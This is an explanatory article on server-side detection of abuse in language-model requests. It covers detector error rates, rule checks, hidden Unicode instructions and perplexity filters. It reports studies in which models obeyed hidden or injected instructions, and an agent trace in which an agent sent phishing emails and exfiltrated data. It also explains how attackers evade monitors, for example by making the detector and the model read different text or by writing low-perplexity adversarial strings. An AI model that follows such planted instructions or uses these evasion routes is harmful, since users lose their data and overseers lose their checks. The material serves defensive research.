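# Server-side analysis of requests to language models: detecting unusual prompts, hidden instructions and changes in user behaviour

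## What a server sees in a request and how detection is scored

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large language models, programs that write text in reply to text, on their own servers. People reach these models through the companies' chat products or through applications that other firms build with them. Each answer begins with a request, a single call to the model that carries the messages, any attached content, definitions of tools the model may use, some settings and account data. The model's provider can inspect the request before the model answers, while it answers and afterwards. A firm that runs an application can do the same with its own users' requests.

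Server-side analysis looks for abuse among mostly harmless requests. It relies on detectors, which are rules, classifiers or models that score how suspicious a request, conversation or account is. Detectors differ in what they read, but because abuse is rare, any of them can look accurate in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Computer-security researchers met the same problem decades earlier.

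### The parts of a request

Suppose a travel agency runs a booking assistant on a provider's model. A customer uploads a hotel confirmation and asks whether she can still cancel without a fee. The agency's software puts her question in a request and sends it to the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model.

The system prompt is text that the agency wrote in advance to set out the assistant's role and limits. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, calls this field "instructions", and the server inserts its contents into the model's context. A detector can also use the system prompt to judge what traffic to expect. For example, a question about culturing bacteria would be out of place for a travel assistant, unlike one about hotel fees.

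The messages come next, and they hold the customer's question and her earlier exchanges with the assistant. Anthropic's API is stateless, so the agency's software resends the whole history with every request. Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that earlier assistant turns need not have come from the model. A sender can therefore invent them, and the server has to check its own records to learn what the model actually answered. OpenAI also lets a request point to a stored conversation, in which case the server supplies the earlier turns.

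The hotel confirmation is sent as an attached document. Tool definitions list the outside functions the model may call, such as a search of hotel prices. Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives each tool a name, an optional description and a schema for its input. When the model requests a tool call, the agency's software can run the tool and send the output back in a further request. In Anthropic's format, this output goes in a message with the role "user", although the customer did not write it. The author may be a hotel or whoever last edited a web page. A check that uses only the role would attribute this text to the customer, so it also needs the label that marks a block as a document or a tool result. This label is lost if the application pastes retrieved text into an ordinary message.

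Generation settings control how the model writes. Temperature sets the amount of randomness, from 0 to 2 at OpenAI and from 0 to 1 at Anthropic. Other settings cap the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that models process) or stream the text as the model produces it. OpenAI's API can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Settings alone rarely reveal harm, but they can help distinguish one client program from another.

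Finally, the server sees data that identifies the sender: the account, the API key (a secret string that proves the right to use the account), the network address of the calling machine and the time. In the travel example, the provider sees the agency's key and usually the address of the agency's server. These are the same for every customer, so thousands of customers can look like one very active user. OpenAI therefore asks applications to add a safety identifier, a stable label of up to 128 characters for each end user, and recommends hashing the username or email address first (converting it to a code that does not show the original). OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the identifier as recommended but not required. Anthropic has a similar field and says that it may use the value to help detect abuse.

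### Four problems

The most familiar problem is misuse by a user who wants something the provider forbids. The user may write a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to make the model give an answer its rules forbid. The user may also try a decomposition attack, which divides the task into requests that each look acceptable. The evidence is in what the user asks for, and is sometimes visible only across several requests.

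In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else places text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model follow instructions that neither the operator nor the user authorised. If the hotel confirmation had contained a hidden line telling the assistant to send the customer's details elsewhere, the customer's own message would still be innocent, and blocking her account would punish the wrong person.

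Mass copying, known as distillation, means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. Any one question may be legitimate, so the signs are the volume and coverage of the requests. A stolen key is a different problem because the person sending the requests is not the account's owner, even though the requests may be ordinary and lawful. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made the same distinction for computer networks, listing attackers who use a legitimate user's identity separately from insiders who abuse their own privileges. The problems overlap in practice, since a thief may use a stolen key to copy answers or ask for malware.

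### Units of analysis and timing

A detector can judge one request, one conversation or one account. A single request is enough to detect an embedded instruction, which is a command placed inside material the model was meant to treat as data. Detecting a task split across several requests may require the conversation, and detecting a sudden change in the volume of use requires the account's history. A stateless monitor judges each request alone, while a stateful one also uses earlier requests. Providers combine the two. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, classifies individual prompts and answers for harmful content, then scores patterns across a customer's use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional.

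The account is also the least certain unit, because one person can open several accounts and a whole company can share one. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes safety identifiers as a way to trace activity to an individual behind a shared account. But OpenAI warns that these identifiers do not carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so an application has to supply the same value each time.

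What a detection can achieve depends on when the check runs. A check before the answer can stop the request, but it adds delay. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs additional checks, and if they fail, the user sees no text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during the conversation. When they flag something, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Later analysis of stored logs comes too late to withhold the answer and requires that the provider kept the records, but it can use slower methods and look across many interactions. Anthropic, for example, summarises single interactions and then examines the summaries for abuse that shows only in aggregate.

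The effect of late detection is clearest with agents, which are models run in a loop that call tools and act on the results. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one of their traces, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people into giving up passwords, and at message 68 it emails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted work before anything harmful had happened, while a flag at message 71 would have come too late to stop the data from being sent. The median window was 10 messages long in their decomposition attacks and only 2 in their injection attacks, so a monitor that checks only periodically could miss the window.

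### Unusual and harmful requests

Many detectors measure how far a request departs from normal traffic, not whether it is harmful. If a linguist pastes in a word list from a language with a few hundred speakers at four in the morning, the text is improbable and the hour is unusual for her account, but the request is harmless. A fraudster's request for a payroll notice that asks staff to confirm their passwords through a link can be polite, fluent and similar to the requests for office emails that models receive every day.

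Intrusion detection has long distinguished anomaly detection from signature detection. In Axelsson's account, anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a user or machine as suspect, while signature detection searches for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable. Anomaly detection may catch attacks nobody has described yet, but an attacker can gradually train the system to treat his activity as normal. Signature detection catches known attacks promptly but tends to miss new ones. A provider that treats a high anomaly score as proof of harm will flag harmless users with unusual prompts, such as a linguist, and miss a fraudster whose prompts look ordinary.

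### Thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates and never lowers either, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

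The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Each AUC describes performance on only one kind of case, so a good score on user misuse is no evidence that a detector can find injected instructions. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations and found that monitors judging the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections, while monitors judging the content of the conversation fell to 0.52 on injections.

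A false positive is also more likely when detection is scored per user or per task instead of per request. If a detector flags 1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, an innocent user who sends 50 requests has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. Real errors tend to cluster on particular users and topics, so the exact figure will differ. For agents, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, therefore reports both the rate for single tool outputs and the share of whole tasks with at least one flagged output.

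### The base rate

Neither error rate tells a reviewer what she most wants to know, which is how many of the alarms in front of her are right. That share, known as precision, also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all traffic that is malicious. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, a detector that catches 90% of the malicious requests raises 90 true alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the 999,900 harmless requests produce about 10,000 false alarms, so about 0.9% of all alarms are correct. The table varies only the false-positive rate.

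| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Improving the detection rate to catch all 100 malicious requests would raise the share of correct alarms only from 0.9% to 1.0% if the false-positive rate stayed at 1%. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of requests.

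Axelsson assumed a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them the traces of two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He could find only one study of anomaly detectors with usable figures, and it reported false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his scenario. The calculation is sound, but he acknowledged that its inputs were guesses. His view that operators stop trusting a system when half its alarms are false rests on research in power stations and factories.

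Recent tests on language-model traffic show the same drop in precision when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) recalculated the precision of a prompt-injection detector for different mixtures of traffic. The detector had an F1 score above 0.98 (F1 combines precision and detection rate). With 90 harmless requests for every 10 malicious ones, 89% of its alarms were correct, but with 999 harmless requests for every malicious one, only 7% were. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879 on synthetic records of agent sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, about 188 of them false. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless traffic, at 11.7% against plainly benign sessions and 3.9% against the benchmark's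 "hard negatives", its harder non-attack cases.

Published evaluations rarely match these conditions. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven of them and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and that none varied the share. Precision and F1 from such a test do not apply to a service where abuse is rare. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report the detection rate with false positives capped at 10%, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* fixes them at 1%. Either limit makes detectors easier to compare, but the table above shows that both are far too high for a usable alarm on every request. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also chose its threshold on the same harmless examples it used for scoring, which inflates the detectors' scores, because a live service has to set the threshold in advance.

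A weak alarm is still useful. In the invented service at a 1% false-positive rate, a flagged request is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and only about ten thousand of the million requests need a closer look. Microsoft uses flags in roughly this way. A flagged prompt may go to a second automated review, often by another language model, and in some cases to a person when that review is not confident enough.

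## Rule-based checks on fields, parameters and hidden characters

Before any classifier or language model runs, the server can check each field of a request against fixed rules. These checks are fast and always give the same result for the same request. Many requests fail them because of ordinary programming mistakes, but some attacks depend on an odd setting, a rewritten conversation or characters that people cannot see, and rules can catch these directly.

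### Types, ranges and roles

Each field must hold the right kind of value. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of the company's text interfaces, requires the number of alternative answers requested to be between 1 and 128. Some fields depend on others. For example, a sender who requests the most likely tokens at each position must also request log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned. Limits can differ even within one company. This interface accepts safety identifiers of up to 64 characters, while the interface OpenAI recommends for new projects accepts up to 128.

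Other rules concern the order of messages. In OpenAI's format, a tool result includes the ID of the call it answers, so a server can reject a result that matches no call. An assistant message must contain text unless it contains a tool call. These rules need regular revision. For example, a check that treated new system instructions mid-conversation as suspicious would now flag a feature that Anthropic supports.

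Such rules test only whether a request is internally consistent. A sender who invents an assistant turn with a tool call can also invent a result with the matching identifier. To catch this, the server has to compare the conversation with something the sender cannot forge.

Anthropic introduced such a check in 2026 and describes it in *Preserved thinking*. Claude often reasons before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the client sends back with later requests. People who wanted to train other models on the reasoning could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The server now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It also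 covers four other models, but only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of distillation abuse among new accounts. On some models, a block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one, which makes it harder to continue from a new account after a ban.

Legitimate software also edits conversations, for example by summarising old turns to save space, inserting reminders or changing the available tools. Its developers have to adapt it or let the server drop the affected reasoning, which can make answers use many more tokens. A mismatch proves that someone changed the history, but the reason could be a copying attempt or a legitimate edit. Anthropic gives no figures for how many copying attempts or honest applications the rule stops. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI changed how GPT-6.2 preserves reasoning after such edits,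 but OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) does not give a reason.

### Tool calls, permissions and the user's task

In the travel example, the customer asked whether she could cancel her hotel without a fee. Suppose the model responds by proposing a call to a tool that cancels bookings, with a booking number as its argument. Before running the call, the agency's software can check whether the argument has the right form, whether this customer is allowed to cancel this booking, and whether she asked for a cancellation.

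The form of a tool call's arguments is the easiest thing to check. OpenAI warns that a model does not always produce valid JSON, the text format that tool calls use, and may invent parameters that the tool does not have. It tells developers to validate the arguments in their own code. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a strict mode that makes the arguments match the tool's schema, although it supports only part of the schema language. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, a request can include at most 20 strict tools. An argument that matches the schema can still contain the wrong data, such as another customer's booking number.

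For that, the software has to look up who owns the booking. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends a similar review for agents that can take sensitive security actions. The application compares each proposed call with the scope approved in advance, denies unauthorised actions and pauses ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person decides. If the review system is unavailable, the application should not proceed. OpenAI also recommends separate limits on which files and networks the agent can reach, which still apply if the reviewer makes a mistake.

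Neither check helps if a hidden line in the hotel confirmation makes the assistant cancel the customer's own booking. The argument is valid and she has the right to cancel, but she did not ask to. A fixed rule can require her confirmation before every cancellation, but judging whether a call fits the conversation usually requires a model. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has offered an automatic review in which a model approves or denies some tool and permission requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk. The changelog entry gives no error rates. Injected text in the conversation may also mislead the reviewing model, whereas the lookup of the booking's owner does not depend on that text.

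### Rare combinations of settings

A request can pass every rule about single fields and still combine their values in a rare way. In an invented example, setting A appears in 2% of a service's requests and setting B in 1%. If senders chose them independently, 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of requests, or 200 per million, would contain both, but only 20 per million logged requests do.

Analysts can express this rarity as surprisal. An event with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits, so halving the probability adds one bit.

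| Event | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.02 | 5.6 bits |
| Setting B | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| Both, if independent | 0.0002 | 12.3 bits |
| Both, as observed | 0.00002 | 15.6 bits |

The pair is ten times rarer than it would be if the two settings were independent, which accounts for the extra 3.3 bits. Senders who use one setting evidently tend to avoid the other, possibly for a harmless reason. OpenAI, for example, advises developers to change temperature or top_p, a second control on randomness, but not both. A request that changes both may come from someone who has not read the advice.

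The estimate also needs a lot of data. A count of 20 in a million requests would vary by about 4 or 5 by chance, and a sample of 50,000 requests would contain the pair about once. The number of pairs is also a problem, because 30 optional settings form 435 of them. If each pair occurred in 20 requests per million, up to 0.87% of all requests would contain at least one rare pair, and a detector that flagged them all could produce thousands of false alarms per million requests.

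An attacker can also make a rare pair of settings look common by sending many requests that use it. If he sent 2,000 such requests among the same million, the pair's frequency would rise to about 2,020 per million and its surprisal would fall to about 9 bits. Counting the accounts that use a pair, rather than the requests, would reduce this effect, as would using a baseline from an earlier period. The baseline should also be specific to the model, because a setting that is common on one model may be invalid on another.

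### Log-probabilities with logit bias

Two settings, log-probabilities and logit bias, became a documented security problem when used together. Log-probabilities help developers measure a model's confidence, and logit bias lets them make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to keep a word out of an answer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could recover the final layer of some production models through ordinary API queries, and that access to both settings cut the cost to about a tenth. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

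Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other changes, forbidding the two settings in the same request while allowing either alone. OpenAI had similarly stopped senders from combining log-probabilities with "echo", another API option, in 2023. Providers could also remove logit bias or replace it with a list of banned tokens, but some developers use it for more than banning words. Adding noise to the model's scores would also hinder the attack, but could make the model less useful.

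OpenAI's reference still lists both fields, with the warning that support varies by model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. The changelog does not connect this with the 2024 attack.

### Settings that newer models reject

Newer models reject many settings that older ones accepted. One is the prefilled assistant turn, in which the sender writes the beginning of an answer and the model continues it. Developers used prefills to set an answer's format or skip its introduction, and some used them to avoid refusals they considered unwanted. A jailbreak could use a prefill in the same way, with the sender writing an agreement for the model to continue from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepts prefills, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models return an error.

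Some restrictions apply only to pairs of parameters. Anthropic lets developers set temperature or top_p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. On Claude Opus 5, developers can turn off thinking except at the two highest effort levels. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, users worked out that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top_p only when reasoning is off. The table shows how the rules differ between models.

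| Model | Settings or pairs that the server rejects |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | temperature together with top_p |
| Claude Opus 5 | disabled thinking together with either of the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | temperature, top_p and top_k; prefilled assistant turns; forced tool calls; fixed thinking budgets; disabled thinking |
| GPT-6 Astra | custom temperature or top_p; log-probabilities |

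Anthropic gives no security reason for the changes in Claude Sonnet 5.5, and they may follow from how the newer models work. A prefill sent to this model is therefore weak evidence of abuse, and most likely comes from a program written for an older model.

### Forbidding a combination or scoring it

A ban needs no threshold or record of earlier requests, and it applies equally to attackers with one account or a thousand. However, honest users also lose the function, and the ban covers only the combinations that someone has thought of. An attacker who sees the error message also knows at once that he needs another method. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that other settings, such as unrestricted temperature, might leak similar information over a series of queries.

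A score keeps the function available and can flag combinations that nobody has banned. But it produces false alarms and may miss an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts. A limit on use lies between the two. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias requests for each prompt. The server would then have to record every user's requests and pool the records across accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

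A provider has good reason to forbid a pair of settings when it knows how the attack works and few honest users need both. If the pair is only rare, a score is more suitable than a ban, and the score should carry little weight unless other evidence supports it.

There is little public evidence on how well such scores work. Carlini and colleagues mention detecting malicious query patterns as an option and warn that earlier detectors of this kind were often vulnerable to attack. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents on request settings give no detection or false-positive rates for alarms based on those settings.

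### Cleaning the text

Text needs its own checks because the characters a server receives can differ from what a person sees. Unicode, the standard computers use for text, includes some characters with no visible form. A server can process the text in several steps, but it should keep the original for comparison.

The first step is normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same text into one. For example, a sender can write "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical, but a simple search for one misses the other. A stronger form also replaces stylistic variants, such as the extra-wide Latin letters in some East Asian texts, with ordinary ones. This can change the meaning, for example by turning "x²" into "x2", so a server may apply the stronger form only to a copy used for searching.

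Normalisation leaves most invisible characters in place. Some are zero-width characters that affect how neighbouring characters join. Others are "tag" characters, which are invisible counterparts of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Attackers can use either group to encode whole sentences that a reader doesn't see.

Deleting every invisible character damages ordinary text. Persian writers use a zero-width non-joiner inside many words to keep two letters from connecting, for example between a verb and its prefix. Deleting it joins the letters and misspells the word, and replacing it with a space splits the word in two. Some Indic scripts also need zero-width characters. In emoji, a zero-width joiner combines a woman and a laptop into one picture of a woman at a computer, and deleting it leaves two pictures. Tag characters distinguish the flag emoji of Scotland, Wales and England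 from a plain black flag.

A better rule takes context into account. A single non-joiner between Persian letters is normal, but dozens of zero-width characters in a row between two English words have no ordinary purpose. The server can delete the long run, keep the single character and record what it removed.

Look-alike characters are visible, so the server has to treat them differently from hidden ones. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different Unicode number, and normalisation does not merge them. A word filter can therefore miss an English word that contains one Cyrillic letter. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of such characters, and a server can use it to make a copy of the text for comparison, in which look-alikes share one form. Applying the table to the original text would corrupt genuine Russian. A mixture of alphabets within one word is a useful warning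 sign, although product names and ordinary Japanese text also mix scripts.

Direction marks control whether software displays text left to right or right to left. Arabic and Hebrew writers need them when they include English names or numbers. The same marks can make the displayed order differ from the stored order, which is usually what a model receives. Boucher and Anderson, cited in *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), used them to hide vulnerabilities in program code from human reviewers. A server can flag marks that force a direction in text that contains only English, and marks that open a change of direction without closing it.

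After these steps, the server can look for passages in encodings such as base64, which represents any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The server decodes strings that fit a known encoding, checks whether the result is readable text, and then cleans and scans that text in the same way. It must remove zero-width characters before decoding because they can make decoding fail. It also needs limits on size and on repeated decoding, or an attacker could use nested encodings to slow it down. Encoded data alone is weak evidence of an attack, because OpenAI's format uses base64 for images, audio and files, and programmers often paste certificates and keys into their questions. The server also can't try every encoding, since a sender can invent one and explain it to the model.

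The last step compares the raw text with what a person would see. The server can render a web page or document as an image, read the visible words with character recognition and look for text that appears only in the source. This can reveal white text on a white background, which character checks miss because every letter is ordinary. It also flags harmless material, including image descriptions for blind readers and the contents of closed menus. Even a deliberately hidden instruction may be well-meant. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a tool that lets teachers hide an instruction in an assignment to recognise answers copied from a chatbot. Cleaning can only expose hidden text, so a detector that interprets its meaning has to judge whether it is a harmful command.

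### Testing models with invisible instructions

*Reverse CAPTCHA* measured whether models act on text that people cannot see. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to give a different answer. He used two encodings, one based on zero-width characters and one on tag characters. The zero-width version needed eight invisible characters for each letter, so a 12-character instruction became 96 characters long.

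Graves tested each encoding under four conditions. In the first, the model received no hint; in the second, the system prompt mentioned that hidden characters were present; and in the third, it gave complete decoding rules. The fourth also gave the complete rules, but the hidden text told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Including one version of each question with nothing hidden, there were 270 test cases. Graves ran them on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 responses. He counted a response as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

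| Model | Compliance without the code tool | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the characters. But the averages in the table include cases in which the system prompt gave the model a hint or the decoding rules. With the tool and decoding instructions, compliance reached 98% to 100% in the worst combinations. Without hints, it was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0% and 11% with it. These lower figures are closer to the risk from an ordinary poisoned document, because someone who controls only a web page or an email cannot normally write the system prompt.

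Searching the decoded text for familiar attack phrases would have missed many successful cases. Claude Opus 4 complied with 32.0% of the plainly worded instructions and 23.9% of those that told it to disregard earlier instructions, even though the second group always came with complete decoding rules. GPT-5.2 complied with 11.8% and 6.1% respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 complied more often when told to disregard earlier instructions, but the decoding rules could account for some of that increase.

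Aiersilan and colleagues obtained much higher compliance without any hints. They used tag characters to hide an instruction in four assignments, asking for a short reminder and a fixed code word in the reply, and ran each assignment three times per model. Claude models up to version 4, Gemini and Grok included the code word every time. One possible reason is that this instruction added something to a normal answer, while Graves's instruction contradicted the visible question. The tests of commercial models also ran through chat products instead of APIs. Each model had only twelve trials, and the ratings drew partly on other people's reports, so the results are better evidence that the method can work than of how often it does.

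### When the detector and the model read different text

If a server removes hidden characters from the copy it sends to its detector but passes the original request to the model, the detector can miss an attack even when it classifies its own input correctly. For example, the detector might receive an innocent question about a hotel while the model receives the same question with a hidden command.

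A detector and the model it guards can also end up reading different text by accident, because models convert text into tokens differently. Aiersilan and colleagues found that tag characters were lost in this conversion in Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout and two Mistral models, but reached Claude and Gemini. A detector built on Llama 3 could therefore miss instructions that Claude or Gemini can read. A detector that reads only the first few pages of a long document can likewise miss instructions that appear later.

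It is hard to tell from outside whether a provider removes hidden characters or the model fails to act on them. The latest GPT-5-series models never produced the code word, and Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI strips tag characters before the model receives them. Graves also found that GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in tag characters, but he suspects the cause is how the model divides text into tokens. With the code tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters, so protection against one encoding did not extend to the other. Applications also cannot rely on other software to remove hidden characters. In tests by Aiersilan and colleagues, tag characters survived Microsoft Word, Google Docs, PDF text export, Gmail and Slack, though posts on X lost them.

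It is safest to give the detector and the model exactly the same text. If the server cleans the text, both should receive the cleaned version, so the cleaning must not damage Persian or emoji. If the server has to preserve the original, the detector should examine both the original and the cleaned copy. The server can also have one model restate a document and pass only the restatement to a second model. This removed the hidden instruction in all 18 trials by Aiersilan and colleagues, but it requires an extra model call and changes the wording, and the first model still receives the original.

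Even scanning the same input the model receives is not enough if the model can run code, because a hidden command may become readable only after the agent decodes it. Graves recommends flagging tool calls that decode invisible characters, although programmers who work with international text write similar code. The server can also scan the tool's output before returning it to the model, as it would scan a new document. In one later test by Aiersilan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 noticed the hidden characters, reported the instructions they encoded and told the user it had not followed them.

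## Measuring how unusual the wording is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a server can use one to measure how improbable a prompt's wording is. This became a common way to look for jailbreaks in 2023, after researchers showed how to search automatically for strings of tokens that make a model comply with forbidden requests. An attacker adds such a string to a request, usually at the end. The string often looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, but every character in it may be visible and valid, so cleaning the text does not remove it.

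### Perplexity

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

Each −log *p* is the surprisal of one token, here with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

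A prompt's perplexity depends on the model that computes it. In their survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that attackers usually compute perplexity with the model they are attacking, while defenders tend to score all prompts with one strong model. A threshold chosen for one scoring model may therefore be wrong for another.

No particular perplexity separates normal text from suspicious text, so the provider has to set the threshold using harmless traffic. If it scores 10,000 harmless prompts, it can aim for a false-positive rate of about 1% by setting the threshold just below the 100 highest scores, and then check the rate on new prompts. A threshold for a rate of 0.01% would depend on a single prompt in this sample, so a provider that wants so few false alarms needs far more data. The sample also has to resemble live traffic,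 because a threshold set on English emails may not suit a coding assistant.

The method goes back to two papers from 2023. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of the strings from one automatic search method had a perplexity above 1,000, according to Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) in *Breaking the Assumptions*. A threshold alone also flagged harmless prompts, so they trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length together. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that the method fails on jailbreaks written by people. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters, one that scores the whole prompt and one that scores it in short stretches, or windows.

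### What windows gain and cost

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short strange passage, such as 20 strange tokens after 180 ordinary ones.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Mean surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary part | 180 | 3 | about 20 |
| Strange part | 20 | 9 | about 8,100 |
| Whole prompt | 200 | 3.6 | about 37 |

Many harmless prompts could have a perplexity of 37. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same strange passage would raise the overall perplexity only from 20 to about 23, so an attacker could hide the passage in a long document.

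A windowed filter computes the perplexity of each window of text and keeps the highest value. If a 20-token window exactly covers the strange passage, its perplexity is about 8,100. If the passage is split evenly between two windows, each window has a mean surprisal of 6 and a perplexity of about 400. Overlapping windows reduce this problem but add more scores that could cross the threshold by chance.

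In tests by Jain and colleagues, checking the prompt in windows also made the filter harder to evade. They changed the attack to search for strings that both worked and had low perplexity. The new strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Giving low perplexity any more weight made the attack ineffective. Even so, they called perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed".

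Scoring windows separately causes more false alarms, because every window is another chance to cross the threshold. If each harmless window has a 0.1% chance of crossing it, a harmless document with 100 independent windows has almost a 10% chance of a false alarm. The provider should therefore set the threshold using the highest window score from each harmless prompt, and preferably compare prompts of similar length.

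Short windows are also sensitive to typing errors. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" had a perplexity of about 137, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raised it to 1,045. Changing "good" to "bad" reversed the meaning but raised the perplexity only to 237. One typing error would barely change the average over a long prompt, but it might sharply raise the average over a window of a few tokens. Scores from longer windows vary less, but they average a short attack with the ordinary text around it.

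### Readable and unreadable attacks on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter on Google DeepMind's own models. In the first tests, a user asked Gemini to summarise an email that contained instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. One attack method added a string of apparently random tokens to these instructions, while two others used only readable language. The filter scored only the email, the part the attacker controlled. Of the window sizes tried, 20 tokens gave the best balance between detections and false alarms.

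With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks on either model.

The filter performed worse in tests on Gemini 2.0, where the instructions arrived in a calendar invitation. Shi and colleagues measured how often each method's best attack text succeeded without being flagged. Compared with no defence, the filter reduced this rate from 98.6% to 97.8% for the unreadable attack, from 100% to 99.8% for one readable method, and from 96.8% to 65.4% for the other.

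Much of the gap between the two experiments may come from how they were scored, though the models and tasks also differed. The first experiment counted the share of attack texts that the filter caught, while the second followed only the most successful text. An attacker who writes many versions needs just one that passes, and can then send it to many people. A filter that catches three quarters of the versions may therefore do little to stop him.

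### Sustained changes in entropy

Newer search methods look for strings that are fluent as well as effective, so their perplexity can fall within the normal range. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change partway through the prompt instead. Their detector uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token before it reads that token:

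*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary

Entropy is low after "The capital of France is", where one continuation is very likely, and higher after "Yesterday I bought a". Surprisal, unlike entropy, depends on which token actually follows.

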